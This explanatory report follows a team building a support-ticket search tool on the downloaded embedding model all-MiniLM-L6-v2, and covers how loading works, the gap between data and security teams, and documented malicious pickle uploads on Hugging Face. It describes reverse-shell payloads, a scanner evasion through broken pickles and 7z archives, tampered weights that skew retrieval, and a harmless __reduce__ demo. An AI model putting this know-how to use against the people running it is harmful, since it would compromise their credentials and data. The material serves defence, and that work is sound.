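# Downloaded embedding models and the gap between data science and security teams

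## What an embedding model is and what a team downloads

An embedding model is a neural network that turns text or an image into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length, so that inputs with similar meanings get nearby vectors. Computers compare numbers far more easily than meanings, so a lot of search, recommendation and question-answering software uses embedding models. Few companies train their own. A data scientist or machine-learning engineer usually picks one from a model hub, a public website where anyone can download pretrained models, and loads it with a line or two of Python. In many companies the security team reviews new outside software, but security teams seldom review this code. The risk depends on what the download contains and what the model can access once it runs.

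Suppose a company has 200,000 old support tickets, and its staff want to find the earlier answer whenever a customer asks something similar. Keyword search works badly here because a message like "I can't get into my account" has no useful word in common with a ticket headed "password reset loop". So a small team of data scientists builds a tool that searches by meaning. Its central part is a model they download, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small English embedding model that is free to use and is the most downloaded model on the largest model hub.

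### How a computer searches by meaning

In *Embedding stores*, nlathia, an engineer who put a similar model into production, writes that the numbers are meaningful enough to train other models on, but that to a person they "would just look like fairly random numbers". To produce them, a tokenizer first splits the text into word pieces, keeping common words whole and breaking rare ones into fragments. The network then computes a vector for each piece, taking the surrounding pieces into account, averages these vectors, and scales the result to length 1. For all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the final vector has 384 numbers, according to the model's card (its description page), which Codesota's *all-MiniLM-L6-v2* reproduces. The network's weights, the numbers that determine these calculations, come from training on pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and its answer. Training adjusts the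 weights until the vectors of paired texts are closer to each other than to those of unrelated texts.

To measure "closer", most systems use cosine similarity. For two vectors a and b,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

where a · b means multiplying the vectors number by number and adding up the products, and |a| is the length of a. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. Two-number vectors are enough to see it work. (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) both have length 1, and their similarity is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. Replace the second with (0.8, −0.6) and the similarity is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. Because all-MiniLM-L6-v2 produces only vectors of length 1, the division drops out and a comparison costs 384 multiplications and a sum. That detail comes from the card of a copy that one user keeps under a personal account, Hugging Face's *all MiniLM L6 v2*.

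Hugging Face, the company behind the largest hub, publishes a worked example with this model and three short sentences. When the query is "The weather is lovely today.", "It's so sunny outside!" ranks first with a similarity of 0.6660, and "He drove to the stadium." ranks second with 0.1046. The two weather sentences have no word in common, so a keyword search would not have matched them. Search needs only the order of the scores, which are not percentages of agreement and are hard to compare between models.

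The ticket team runs the model once over all its old tickets and puts the results in a vector database, which stores embeddings and returns those nearest to a query. Each vector is stored with the ticket's text or number so that a search can return something readable. At four bytes per number, 200,000 vectors take up about 307 megabytes, which fits easily in a laptop's memory. The model ignores everything after the first 256 word pieces and gives no warning, so the team has to split long tickets into chunks and embed each one, which makes the true figure somewhat higher. When a new question arrives, the same model turns it into a vector and the database finds the nearest stored vectors. Comparing the question with every vector gets slow when there are many millions of them, so databases then use an index that skips most of the collection, at a small risk of missing a good match.

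Many teams add a stage called retrieval-augmented generation, in which software pastes the nearest documents into the prompt of a large language model and the model writes an answer from them. In the ticket team's case, a customer would get a reply drafted from the five or ten most similar old tickets. The embedding model's ranking determines which tickets the language model receives, so a fault in the ranking can change the reply even when the language model works correctly.

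### The hub and its most downloaded model

Hugging Face hosted more than 3 million public models at the start of December 2026, along with a million datasets and 1.5 million small applications. These figures come from the company's autumn review, as cited in 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news report. Users added about 2 million repositories of all kinds in the first ten months of the year, and in September roughly one in seven new repositories came from software that identified itself as an AI agent.

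Anyone with a free account can upload a model, so a model's full name includes both the account name and the model name. The full name of the ticket team's choice is sentence-transformers/all-MiniLM-L6-v2. Sentence Transformers is the project behind the Python library that most people use to load such models. Its documentation, *Pretrained Models*, points to the project's own models and to more than 6,000 others published by outside users. A copy can have the same model name as the original, as the personal copy with the helpful card does, so only the account name distinguishes them.

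A model's presence on the Hugging Face hub does not mean the company has approved it. Hugging Face's content policy forbids models designed to gain unauthorised access or to generate malicious code, but the company enforces the policy after publication, and unevenly. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported that in early October the company took down a model whose uploader marketed it for offensive cyberattacks, but left up several others from the same account that were advertised as "unrestricted" or stripped of their refusals. Those were language models, and their danger lay in what they would do for a willing user, so the case matters to a team downloading an embedding model only as evidence that Hugging Face does not vouch for the models it hosts.

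On 3 September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face, which runs the hub, for $12.93 billion. The purchase is expected to be completed in the first half of 2027, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026). In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), put the number of users at more than 18 million, compared with the 13 million that Hugging Face (2026) had given for 2025. He promised that the platform would stay open to every model builder and would not require Nvidia's hardware.

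Of all those models, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 is the most downloaded by a wide margin. In *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, Friedman sampled the 3,000 most downloaded models on 9 July 2026 and counted 255.4 million downloads for this one, 9.1% of the sample's total. This monthly figure has hardly changed. Hugging Face displayed 260 million in May, and the newest count, on the search vendor Mixpeek's page *all-MiniLM-L6-v2*, was 251.0 million in September. A multilingual embedding model from the same project had 48 million in May. In July, Hugging Face showed 95.3 million for BERT, a language model from 2018, and 10.8 million for a newer embedding model from Alibaba's Qwen family.

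Friedman points out that downloads count file retrievals, not users or workloads. A server that starts with an empty disk fetches the model again each time, so 250 million downloads may well come from a far smaller number of teams. Each fetch also carries a security risk, because a changed file could arrive. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the company's mid-year report, lists 1.55 billion downloads of the model in seven months but only 5,156 "likes". It also reports that no model from 2026 is in the top 25 by downloads, and that thirteen of those 25 date from 2022. Teams seem to choose a small model once and then keep it for years.

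### What is in the folder

A model repository is the folder on a hub that holds one model. This one is small by current standards: 22.7 million weights, at four bytes each, come to about 91 megabytes, and the model runs acceptably on an ordinary processor. Hugging Face's *all-MiniLM-L6-v2* listed these files, among others, when the repository was almost three years old:

| File | Size | What it holds |
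|---|---|---|
| model.safetensors | 90.9 MB | The weights, in a format that stores only weights and cannot itself run code |
| pytorch_model.bin | 90.9 MB | The same weights as a pickle, Python's format for saving objects |
| config.json | 612 bytes | The shape of the network, such as its type and number of layers |
| modules.json | 349 bytes | The stages a text passes through, each with the name of a Python class |
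| tokenizer.json and vocab.txt | 466 kB and 232 kB | The rules and vocabulary for cutting text into word pieces |
| 1_Pooling | a folder | The setting for averaging the vectors of the pieces |
| train_script.py | 13.2 kB | A Python program from the model's training, which the loading library ignores |

The rest is more copies of the weights for other software. The safetensors copy was then only four months old, while the pickle had been there for almost three years. For most of that time, anyone who loaded this model in the usual way opened a pickle.

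### What one line of code does

The team's loading code is a single call, `SentenceTransformer("all-MiniLM-L6-v2")`. If a local folder has that name, the library uses it. If not, the library adds the project's account name to the front and requests that repository from the hub. Unless the team has pinned the download to one exact version, it gets whatever the main branch holds that day, and the branch can change without the team's knowledge. Hugging Face's listing in May 2026 dated the last update of all-MiniLM-L6-v2 to March 2025, but by July the date had become 1 June. The maintainers may have corrected only the description, but few of the people behind those 250 million monthly downloads are likely to have checked.

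Next the library fetches the files it needs: modules.json and the other small configuration files, the tokenizer, and one copy of the weights, preferably the safetensors one. It saves them in a cache on disk so that later starts on the same machine can reuse them. Up to this point the outside content has only been stored, and a malicious file in the cache does no harm until something opens it.

The risk begins when the library builds the model. The library reads modules.json, which lists the model's stages, and imports the Python class named for each one. This model uses only the library's own classes, so importing them runs only code the team has already installed. Other repositories include their own Python files and point to those instead. The library should run such files only if the team has turned on a setting called trust_remote_code. To build the network, the library reads its dimensions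 from config.json, creates an empty network and fills in the weights. Loading weights from a safetensors file only copies numbers, but opening a pickle file can run code that an attacker has placed inside.

When the model runs, the tokenizer splits a ticket into tokens, and the network turns them into a vector by multiplying and adding. Weights alone cannot open a file or a network connection, but they determine every vector, so someone who tampers with them can make the search return the wrong documents without running any hostile code.

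The ticket team encounters executable outside content at two points while the model is being assembled: in the classes that modules.json or config.json refers to, and in the weights file if it is a pickle. Everything else in the folder works as data. The person typing the line sees none of this, because a repository with only safetensors weights and standard classes loads with the same call as one that opens a pickle.

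### Why this component is sensitive

A search model has to process every document that anyone may later want to find. For the ticket team, those documents contain names, addresses, complaints and the occasional password that a customer pasted in by mistake. nlathia describes a company that wanted to train classifiers on customer data that most employees were not allowed to see. Its engineers installed a public pretrained model inside the production system, where the data originated, and gave the data scientists only the embeddings. This was a sensible privacy measure, but it meant that a model from a public source handled raw data that the company's own data scientists could not open.

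The vectors need protection too. nlathia cites a 2020 paper, *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, in which attacks recovered between 50% and 70% of the input words from popular sentence embeddings. He judged that such an attack on his own company would take a very large effort, and outsiders had no access to its embeddings. The ticket team would still be wrong to treat its vector database as anonymised, because a thief who copied it could recover a fair part of the tickets' text even if that text was stored elsewhere.

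The script that embeds the tickets needs a password for the ticket database and usually another for the vector database. Both are commonly stored in environment variables, where any code in the same process can read them, including code that runs while the model loads. That code can often reach the internet too, because the script had to connect to the hub to download the model. An attacker who gets a single function to run during loading may want only this access and have no interest in embeddings.

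Replacing the model later is harder than replacing most software libraries. Vectors from two different models are not comparable, even if both have 384 numbers, so a new model means recomputing every stored vector. For 200,000 tickets and a model this small, that takes little computing. The harder part is updating what people have built on the vectors, including hand-tuned similarity thresholds and classifiers that take the old vectors as input, while keeping search working. nlathia's team chose one encoder (another word for such a model) by its results on public research datasets, put it into production, and found itself "stuck with it for the time being". When the team later began to try others, it had to keep track of which encoder each downstream model depended on.

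## How responsibility moved from database administrators to machine-learning engineers

The script that embeds the support tickets needs an account on the ticket database, and somebody has to create that account and decide what it can read. In a traditionally run company, that person is a database administrator, who looks after the databases and is responsible for the data in them. In many companies today, a data engineer copies the tickets, and a data scientist runs the script on that copy, using a model that nobody outside the team has heard of. Some of the administrator's responsibility has passed to the machine-learning engineer. But checking downloaded models was never part of the administrator's job, and many companies still have not assigned it to anyone.

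### What the administrator controlled

Database administrators could control access because the database software rejects any request that nobody has allowed. To let a reporting tool read open tickets, an administrator created an account for it and gave that account one right, with a command such as `GRANT SELECT ON open_tickets TO reporting`. The tool could then read that table but not change it or see the payment records stored beside it. This practice follows the principle of least privilege, which gives each account only the rights its task needs.

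Changes to the schema, the structure of the tables, also went through the administrator. A developer who wanted a new column wrote a script, tried it on a test copy and handed it over. The administrator ran it on the live database at an agreed hour, with a plan for undoing it. Administrators kept audit logs of who had read or changed what. They also made backups, and careful administrators practised restoring them.

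These tasks followed the principle of separation of duties, which means that no single person can both do damage and hide it. The developer who wrote a change did not apply it, and a manager, not the administrator, decided who was allowed to see the payroll. In strict companies, the audit log went to a machine where the administrator could not edit it.

Many companies fell short of this. Their applications often ran under a single account with full privileges, to avoid arguments over access. Even in a well-run database, the controls covered only the data stored there. Once a colleague with permission to read the tickets exported them to a file, the database's grants and logs no longer applied to the copy.

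### How the data left the database

Copying data was once specialised work too. Companies have long kept a data warehouse, a second database for analysis, and they used to fill it overnight with graphical tools that few people knew how to operate. Maxime Beauchemin joined Facebook in 2011 to do this work as a business intelligence engineer and left in 2013 as a data engineer, though he had not been promoted or given a new post. In a 2017 essay, he wrote that engineers had replaced the graphical tools with their own code. Storage had also become cheap, and newer databases let a team change the structure of its data as it went along, which removed "the need to get full consensus and buy-in prior to development" that had given administrators their control.

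Beauchemin thought data was too central to a company for only certain roles to manage its flow. Data scientists, analysts and software engineers now helped build the data warehouse, and he admitted that the result was often "much more chaotic". At Airbnb, the data engineers kept strict rules for a core set of tables. His list of skills for data engineers includes SQL (the query language of databases), data modelling, pipeline design and a broad knowledge of tools, but not access control. He hoped the essay would serve as a manifesto and drew on five years in Silicon Valley, so it probably describes an average hospital or insurer less well.

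Data lakes and cloud warehouses shifted responsibility further. A data lake holds files of any kind in cheap cloud storage, and whoever reads them later decides how to structure the data. A cloud warehouse is a database that a team rents and can fill with its own tables without waiting for anyone to install a server. Both have access controls, often good ones, but the team that copies the data there usually sets them.

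Copies also acquire users that nobody planned for. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, warned that the quick wins of machine learning bring massive maintenance costs later. One cause it listed is "undeclared consumers", systems that use a model's output without its owner's knowledge. Suppose a sales analyst finds the table of ticket vectors and uses it to predict which customers will cancel. If someone tampers with the embedding model, those predictions go wrong too, and the ticket team does not know that they exist. A database administrator who had to approve every account would at least have had a list of who could use the table.

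Machine learning added a need for bulk access to data. Anley, of the security firm NCC Group, told PortSwigger, a web-security company that also publishes news, that developers need large volumes of data within reach because experiments are a crucial part of their work. He also pointed out that a trained model has no role-based access control, because all its training data ends up in the same model. A vector database can cause a similar problem. If the ticket database hides legal complaints from ordinary support staff, the search tool will still show them unless the team rebuilds that restriction in the new system.

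The people who took on this work have several job titles. *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), an interview study, distinguishes data engineers, who build the pipelines that prepare data, from data scientists, who explore the data for insights. Machine-learning engineers need both sets of skills as well as software engineering. Many people who handle data have neither "data" nor "ML" in their titles. *A Multivocal Review of MLOps Practices, Challenges and Open Issues* (2024) adds MLOps engineers, who keep the automated pipeline stable and work with every other role. MLOps means the tools and routines for building, deploying and maintaining models. The review also describes technical and solution architects, who evaluate systems from a regulatory point of view alongside their design work.

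The job market offers little evidence of this shift. Datanami's *Why 2018 Will Be The Year Of The Data Engineer* (2018) reported that businesses increasingly could not find enough data engineers. That shows demand for the new role, but it doesn't show that data engineers replaced database administrators, since a company can employ both.

### Which duties moved and which nobody took

In a company like the ticket team's, the duties might now be divided like this:

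| Duty | In the ticket database | In the embedding pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts and least privilege | The administrator | The engineers, perhaps with one broad account for the whole team |
| Schema changes | The administrator, from a developer's script | The data engineers, in their own code |
| Audit logs | The database records each query | The database records that the script read every ticket, but not what the script did next |
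| Backups | The administrator or the cloud provider | The engineers, who can recompute the vectors if they still have the same model |
| Separation of duties | Developer and administrator | One person may choose, download and run the model |
| Checking a downloaded model | Does not arise | Often nobody |

The administrator still has a job, and the original database may be as well protected as ever. The engineers took over access and structure for the copies because they could not work without either. Audit logs and separation of duties are easier to lose because a pipeline runs without them. The duty in the last row is new, so no one could hand it over.

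*Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (Mink, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence that such duties go unassigned. Mink and colleagues interviewed 21 people who build models or prepare data for them, mostly data scientists and data engineers, about defending models against attack. One data scientist said there was "no person as such" responsible for security. A machine-learning engineer said it was "not my problem, actually" and belonged to the security programmer. Only one of the 21 reported a dedicated team for attacks on models. Data scientists did not know what checks the data engineers had made, and one data engineer knew little about what the models would do with the data. The sample may exaggerate this isolation because it was recruited through Upwork, a site for freelancers, who see less of a client's organisation than permanent employees do. Some participants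 did have security teams that inspected their systems and tried to break into the infrastructure.

A questionnaire from 2020 gives a milder picture. For *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems*, Boenisch, Battis and colleagues (2021) asked practitioners who was responsible for model security at their workplace. Most named themselves, a group or a designated expert, but some answered "nobody", in large companies as well as small ones. A few added that the job fell to whoever deployed the model, which in the ticket team's case is the person who typed the line that downloads it.

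### Why ordinary controls miss the work

Companies have controls for code from outside. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual sequence. A developer commits code to source control, the shared record of a project's code. The commit triggers a build and tests, then an automatic deployment, and security tools run at each step, so all of these controls depend on the commit.

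Machine-learning engineers do much of their work before committing any code, or without committing it at all. Kyle Gallatin, a machine-learning engineer at the careers platform Handshake who previously worked at Pfizer and Etsy, described his habits in a 2024 episode of the mnemonic security podcast, *ML Engineers these days*. He often works in a notebook, a document in which a person writes and runs code a few lines at a time, on his own computer or a rented cloud machine. If the code never reaches a repository, the automatic checks for known vulnerabilities never run. In a typical week he might install five new Python libraries to see what they do and download five models to compare them. At half a day each, reviewing them would take one person a full working week.

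He admitted that he was not sure what security checks Hugging Face made on the models. "Sometimes I'm just blindly downloading large bin files", he said. Files with the .bin extension are often pickles.

Committing the notebook would solve only part of the problem. A tool that checks a project's dependencies typically reads its list of installed packages. The ticket team's list includes the sentence-transformers library and its version number, but the model is named only in a line of Python, so a tool that reads the list will not find it.

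Many companies also run an internal store of packages and tell their staff to install from there. In Metacast's *Niv Braun on AI Security Measures and Emerging Threats* (2025), Niv Braun said that such stores did not scan models at all. He also said that nobody scanned the code in data scientists' notebooks, while software developers had all of theirs scanned. Braun is the chief executive of Noma Security, which sells products to fill these gaps, so he has a reason to exaggerate. But the host, a software engineer who had moved into data science, said he had never seen anyone scan a notebook for vulnerabilities either. Braun also quoted an unnamed head of data science at a Fortune 500 company who expected to be fired within two years over the models his staff used from Hugging Face. Braun's commercial interest weakens this anecdote as evidence, but it does suggest that some managers know about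 the gap and leave it open.

A software developer can usually test a new feature on invented records, but a data scientist comparing how well models find the right ticket has to test them on real tickets. Gallatin said that a notebook may need production data for this reason. The company's least examined code then runs in the same process as some of its most sensitive data.

His figures come from work on large language models, and a team that needs one embedding model downloads far less. But the ticket team may well have loaded four or five candidates before choosing one, and each had the same access as the chosen model. A malicious candidate could have used that access even if the team later rejected it.

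Habit and office politics also keep the two groups apart. The podcast's host, Robby Peralta, who works for a security company, said he asks clients whether they know their own AI developers, and they say they have had no reason to. Gallatin recalled products being delayed by two weeks because security staff first saw them just before release. At Pfizer, his group was not really an engineering team and did not routinely work with security, so each encounter began with a list of demands. In his later jobs, the security staff understood machine learning better than he had expected. The gap seems to vary a good deal between companies.

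### What machine-learning staff know about security

If the security team does not see the download, the engineer's own judgement is the remaining check. Most research on that judgement is several years old and concerns adversarial machine learning, meaning attacks through a model's training data, inputs or outputs. An engineer who does not know about these attacks can still be careful about opening unfamiliar files, so the research is only indirect evidence of how engineers treat downloaded models.

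For a 2020 study, Siva Kumar and colleagues, all at Microsoft, interviewed a developer and a security person at each of 28 organisations, 18 of them with more than 1,000 employees. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. (The paper's introduction gives the figure as 25 of 28, which does not match its table.) Asked which single attack would hurt most, ten organisations chose poisoning, which is tampering with training data. None chose an attack on the machine-learning supply chain or on software dependencies, the two options closest to a malicious download. This probably understates their concern about malicious downloads, because each could name only one threat and four named backdoored models, for which the paper cites the same example as for supply-chain attacks. Many of the security staff assumed that libraries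 such as PyTorch and TensorFlow had already been tested against such attacks, because large companies publish them.

Boenisch and colleagues measured individual knowledge with an online questionnaire. Of the 1,471 people who visited the link, 94 finished the questionnaire, and excluding students left 83. A later paper incorrectly describes the study as 72 interviews. Twenty-four percent of respondents had never heard of any of four attacks on models, even though the questionnaire explained each one. Sixty-five percent called securing models important or very important, but this view had almost no correlation with awareness (0.07). Years of machine-learning experience correlated more strongly with awareness (0.36), while academic degrees made no measurable difference. People who volunteer for a security survey are probably more interested in the subject than their colleagues, so awareness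 in the profession may have been even lower.

*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger survey, which covered security knowledge in general. Of the 139 practitioners, 82% rated themselves knowledgeable about machine learning and 34.5% rated themselves knowledgeable about security.

Newer work adds little. In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity. Concern about attacks on models was associated with education in security (p = 0.017) but not with education in machine learning (p = 0.101). This fits the general picture, but with 12 people, one or two different answers could change the result. The paper also reports on 15 students who tried two hacking exercises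 against small models. Afterwards, more of them rejected the idea that machine learning and security are unrelated. Ten of the 15 already specialised in information security, so this is weak evidence of how data scientists would respond.

Appel (2025), in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, concludes from a literature review that security awareness is generally low, but relies on older studies, including one by Boenisch and colleagues. Appel also cites a 2022 study in which fewer than half of the models had a model card, and fewer than a fifth of the cards had anything in the section on risks and limitations. An engineer who wants to check a model before loading it may therefore find little documentation.

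This evidence doesn't establish how much machine-learning teams know in late 2026. Braun himself said in early 2025 that language models had finally made security teams pay attention to data and AI staff, so the older percentages may well be too pessimistic by now.

### The case that this is ordinary security

Some practitioners think worries about security risks specific to machine learning are overdone. Gallatin estimated that doing data and software security properly covers "like 95%" of what a machine-learning application needs. His security colleagues mostly wanted him to control access to data and keep internal services off the public internet, as they would for any other software. The attack he had seen himself exploited a lapse in these basics. Someone put a notebook on the internet without proper protection, strangers used it to mine Bitcoin, and Google sent a warning.

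The survey by Grosse and colleagues supports him. Before mentioning any particular attack, they asked the 139 practitioners for their most pressing security challenges and sorted the answers by topic. Ordinary security, such as access control, came up 35 times, and attacks specific to machine learning came up 21 times. One respondent named the open-source supply chain. They also asked about real incidents. Five descriptions fitted an attack on machine learning, but in two of those the respondents doubted that the act was deliberate. Four others were clearly ordinary security incidents, again including crypto-miners.

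*Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 15 people at European start-ups, who mixed up attacks on models with ordinary security. When the interviewers asked one of them about backdoors, meaning hidden behaviour in a network, he answered that the only way in would be through Python modules "that are somewhat wicked". The researchers counted this as confusion, but it is a rather good answer for a team about to download an embedding model.

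This view is mostly right about the kind of harm. A model file that steals a database password is malware, and security teams have dealt with malware and stolen passwords for decades. Tampered weights, which need no hostile code, are the main exception. The argument is weaker where it assumes that the people who know how to handle the ordinary 95% are in a position to do so. One of Mink and colleagues' interviewees, a data scientist and manager who worked on models for a bank, felt "covered" because the security team would be the first line of defence. The same person said of that team, "We have never worked on a project together".

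## Model files that run code when opened: the malicious uploads of 2024 and 2025

The simplest way to hide malware in a model is to put it in a pickled weights file, which runs the malware when opened. Security companies reported such files on Hugging Face in February 2024 and February 2025. Many of the files were probably researchers' tests, and neither report names anyone who lost data. But the method works, and before version 3.1.0 the sentence-transformers library did nothing to stop it.

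### How a pickle runs code

Python holds a running model as a set of objects, such as layers, settings and blocks of numbers. Pickle saves these objects as a list of instructions for rebuilding them, and Python opens the file by carrying out those instructions in order. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the program that does this as a small virtual machine with a stack, a pile of values that the instructions add to and take from. Most instructions are routine, like adding a number to the stack. But STACK_GLOBAL imports any Python function or class by name, and REDUCE calls a function with arguments from the stack.

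Pickle needs these instructions because copying values is not enough to restore every object. An object may have to read its numbers from another file, for example. So a class can have a method named `__reduce__`, which returns a function and its arguments. Pickle writes both into the file, and Python calls the function when someone opens it. The author of the class can choose any function. This example uses `print`, which only displays text:

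```python
import pickle

class Note:
    def __reduce__(self):
        return (print, ("This line ran while the file was opening.",))

saved = pickle.dumps(Note())
pickle.loads(saved)
```

The last line prints the sentence, although it appears only to load a saved object. The saved data consist of the names `builtins` and `print`, a STACK_GLOBAL instruction that imports that function, the sentence, a REDUCE instruction that calls the function with the sentence, and a stop mark. They don't include the Note class, so the call also works on a computer that has never had that class. Pickle can call Python functions that start other programs in the same way. On the ticket team's machine, such a program could read the database passwords stored in environment variables.

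PyTorch, the machine-learning library underneath sentence-transformers, saves models with pickle by default. According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* (2026), the saved file is normally a ZIP archive in which one file, data.pkl, holds the instructions and separate files hold the numbers. Harmless models also call functions. Kellas and colleagues found that 76 models for the sentence-transformers library imported five different functions and classes in total and called two. A checker therefore has to distinguish normal calls from abnormal ones, rather than reject every file that contains a call.

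### JFrog's hundred models

JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*, published in February 2024, reported around 100 models with real, harmful payloads. A payload is the part of malware that does the damage. JFrog sells software for storing and checking packages, and its researchers were scanning every new upload to Hugging Face several times a day.

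Their main example was a PyTorch file in a repository named goober2, which a new user, baller423, had uploaded. Loading it would have started a reverse shell, in which the victim's computer connects to the attacker's server and runs the commands it receives. Firewalls usually let a data scientist's computer make outbound connections, though they tend to block inbound ones from strangers. The code worked on Windows and other systems. The researchers extracted it with fickling, a tool that can list a pickle's instructions without running them.

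The server's address belonged to KREONET, a South Korean research network. After goober2 disappeared from the hub, the same code turned up in other models, with different server addresses. One came from an account named star23, whose owner had warned on the model's page against downloading it. To learn what the attacker wanted, JFrog set up a honeypot, a decoy computer cut off from anything valuable, and filled it with fake passwords and the programs a data scientist typically uses. The decoy connected to the attacker's server but received no commands, and the connection ended after a day.

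JFrog concluded that researchers or AI practitioners may have made these models, but it still criticised the publication of a working attack that connected to a real server. A model that opens a reverse shell is dangerous to anyone who loads it, whatever its author intended.

The figure of 100 is hard to interpret. JFrog wrote that it excluded false positives and counted only harmful payloads, but also that most "malicious" payloads on the hub were attempts by researchers or bug-bounty hunters to get code to run, such as one that only opened the calculator on a Mac. Even if JFrog left all of those out, its own main example may have been a test. *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, a news summary, says many of the other flagged models also seemed to come from KREONET. Criminals probably made well under 100 of the files. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites another JFrog count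 of 400 models with malicious code among more than a million, or fewer than one in 2,500.

Several users reported that another model from star23 contained a dangerous payload, and Hugging Face then blocked it. JFrog took the reports as a sign that these users had been victims. The users may equally have read the file or seen a warning, since Hugging Face marks suspicious pickle files as unsafe but still lets people download them.

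### nullifAI

ReversingLabs (2025), a company that sells malware-detection software, announced on 6 February 2025 that it had found two repositories containing four malicious files in total. It named the discovery nullifAI. The payload was again a reverse shell that adapted to the operating system and connected to a fixed address. One repository was called glockr1/ballr7, which is close enough to baller423 that the same person or an imitator may have uploaded it.

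Hugging Face's scanner had flagged neither model. ReversingLabs thought the likely reason was that the files were compressed as 7z archives instead of PyTorch's usual ZIP. The 7z format also made the attack much weaker, because PyTorch's ordinary loading function cannot open it. A data scientist who ran the usual line of code would have got an error and no infection. The payload could run only if a person or another program unpacked the archive first.

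The pickles inside were broken too, with instructions that became invalid shortly after the payload. ReversingLabs tested the effect with a harmless pickle that wrote a line of text to a file, inserting one stray instruction just before the stop mark. Python reported an error at that instruction, but the text file was already on the disk, because Python carries out each instruction as it reads it. The scanner had warned about the intact version, but for the broken one it reported an error and missed the dangerous call, because it checked that the file was valid before looking for such calls. An engineer comparing several models could easily take the loading error for a faulty upload and move on.

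ReversingLabs reported the models on 20 January 2025. Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours and changed its scanner to handle broken pickles. ReversingLabs thought the uploads looked more like a proof of concept than a real campaign, partly because they did not imitate any popular model. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, an industry group, included the case in its catalogue of supply-chain compromises. Its entry, *nullifAI*, lists the removal and the scanner fix as the impact and mentions no victim.

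### Signs of real attackers

The uploads that Rapid7, another security company, describes in *From .pth to p0wned* are harder to explain as research. It found several malicious PyTorch files on one Hugging Face account. Opening them would have downloaded and run a remote-access trojan, a program that lets an outsider operate the computer. The trojan's maker built it with VShell, a tool that a suspected Chinese state group has used in real attacks, and hid the controlling server behind a legitimate Cloudflare service.

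These files were poorly suited to tricking people who wanted a model, though, because anyone who checked their size would have known they didn't contain one. Two were 495 bytes and a third was 1,583 bytes, while the weights of all-MiniLM-L6-v2 take up about 91 million bytes. The attacker may have wanted Hugging Face mainly as a respectable-looking place to store malware. Hugging Face was already showing a warning about the files, and Rapid7 names no victim.

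*BC-Breaking Change*, a notice to PyTorch developers by mikaylagawarecki, cites a case with a known victim, in which an intern at ByteDance attacked the company's training of large models. Among other things, the intern put code into checkpoints, the files in which a training run saves its progress. The attack required no public hub, only colleagues or programs that opened pickles as part of their normal work.

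### What sentence-transformers did with these files

Before version 3.1.0, sentence-transformers opened PyTorch files without restricting which functions those files could call, according to *Arbitrary Code Execution Affecting sentence-transformers package, versions [,3.1.0)*, published on 3 October 2024 in Snyk's database of flaws in open-source packages. The entry lists no number from CVE, the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities, so a tool that checks only CVE numbers would probably miss the flaw.

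Users could easily overlook the fix as well. The release notes for Sentence Transformers 3.1.0 describe new training features at length but mention the security change in only one line, near the end of the full list of changes. The same release let model authors ship their own Python code with a model, which carries a separate risk.

A team that used all-MiniLM-L6-v2 itself was better protected, because Sentence Transformers ignores a pickle file when the repository also has a safetensors copy. *UKPLab/sentence-transformers v3.0.1* extended safetensors support to every model of this type. But the library could still open a repository that contained only a pickle, so an attacker could avoid this protection by leaving out the safetensors copy.

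### PyTorch's restricted mode

Version 3.1.0 opens PyTorch weights with `weights_only=True`. PyTorch then uses its own pickle reader, which cannot import new code and calls only the functions on a fixed list. The list, in *_weights_only_unpickler.py*, includes the functions that rebuild tensors (blocks of numbers), the class for a model's trainable parameters and two standard Python containers. It does not include `print`, so loading the example would stop with an error.

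PyTorch added this mode in version 1.13, in November 2022, but for two years users had to turn it on themselves, until it became the default in version 2.6. By then a researcher, Ji'an Zhou, had found that a malicious file could run code even with the mode on. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry dated 18 April 2025 in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, lists the flaw as affecting version 2.5.1 and earlier and rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10. In OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* (2025), Zhou noted that people had turned to this mode because they knew the ordinary one was unsafe.

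The flaw also made fixes in other software ineffective. vLLM, a program that runs language models on servers, had added `weights_only=True` to fix a similar problem, but Averlon's *GHSA-ggpf-24jw-3fcw* explains that this did not work with PyTorch versions before 2.6.0. Likewise, if the ticket team had updated sentence-transformers to 3.1.0 but kept PyTorch 2.5.1, a well-made malicious pickle in an embedding model could still have run its code.

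Zhou then found a second flaw in the restricted mode, which Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) dates to 27 January 2026. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1856* (2026) explains that PyTorch did not check some instructions and sizes properly, so a malicious file could corrupt the program's memory and possibly run code that way. PyTorch fixed this in version 2.10.0. A team's protection therefore depends a good deal on its PyTorch version:

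| PyTorch version | Loading a pickle with default settings | Known flaws in the restricted mode |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1.13 | Unrestricted | The mode does not exist |
| 1.13 to 2.5.1 | Unrestricted | Running code (CVE-2025-32434) and corrupting memory (CVE-2026-24747) |
| 2.6 until 2.10 | Restricted | Corrupting memory (CVE-2026-24747) |
| 2.10 and later | Restricted | Both of these fixed |

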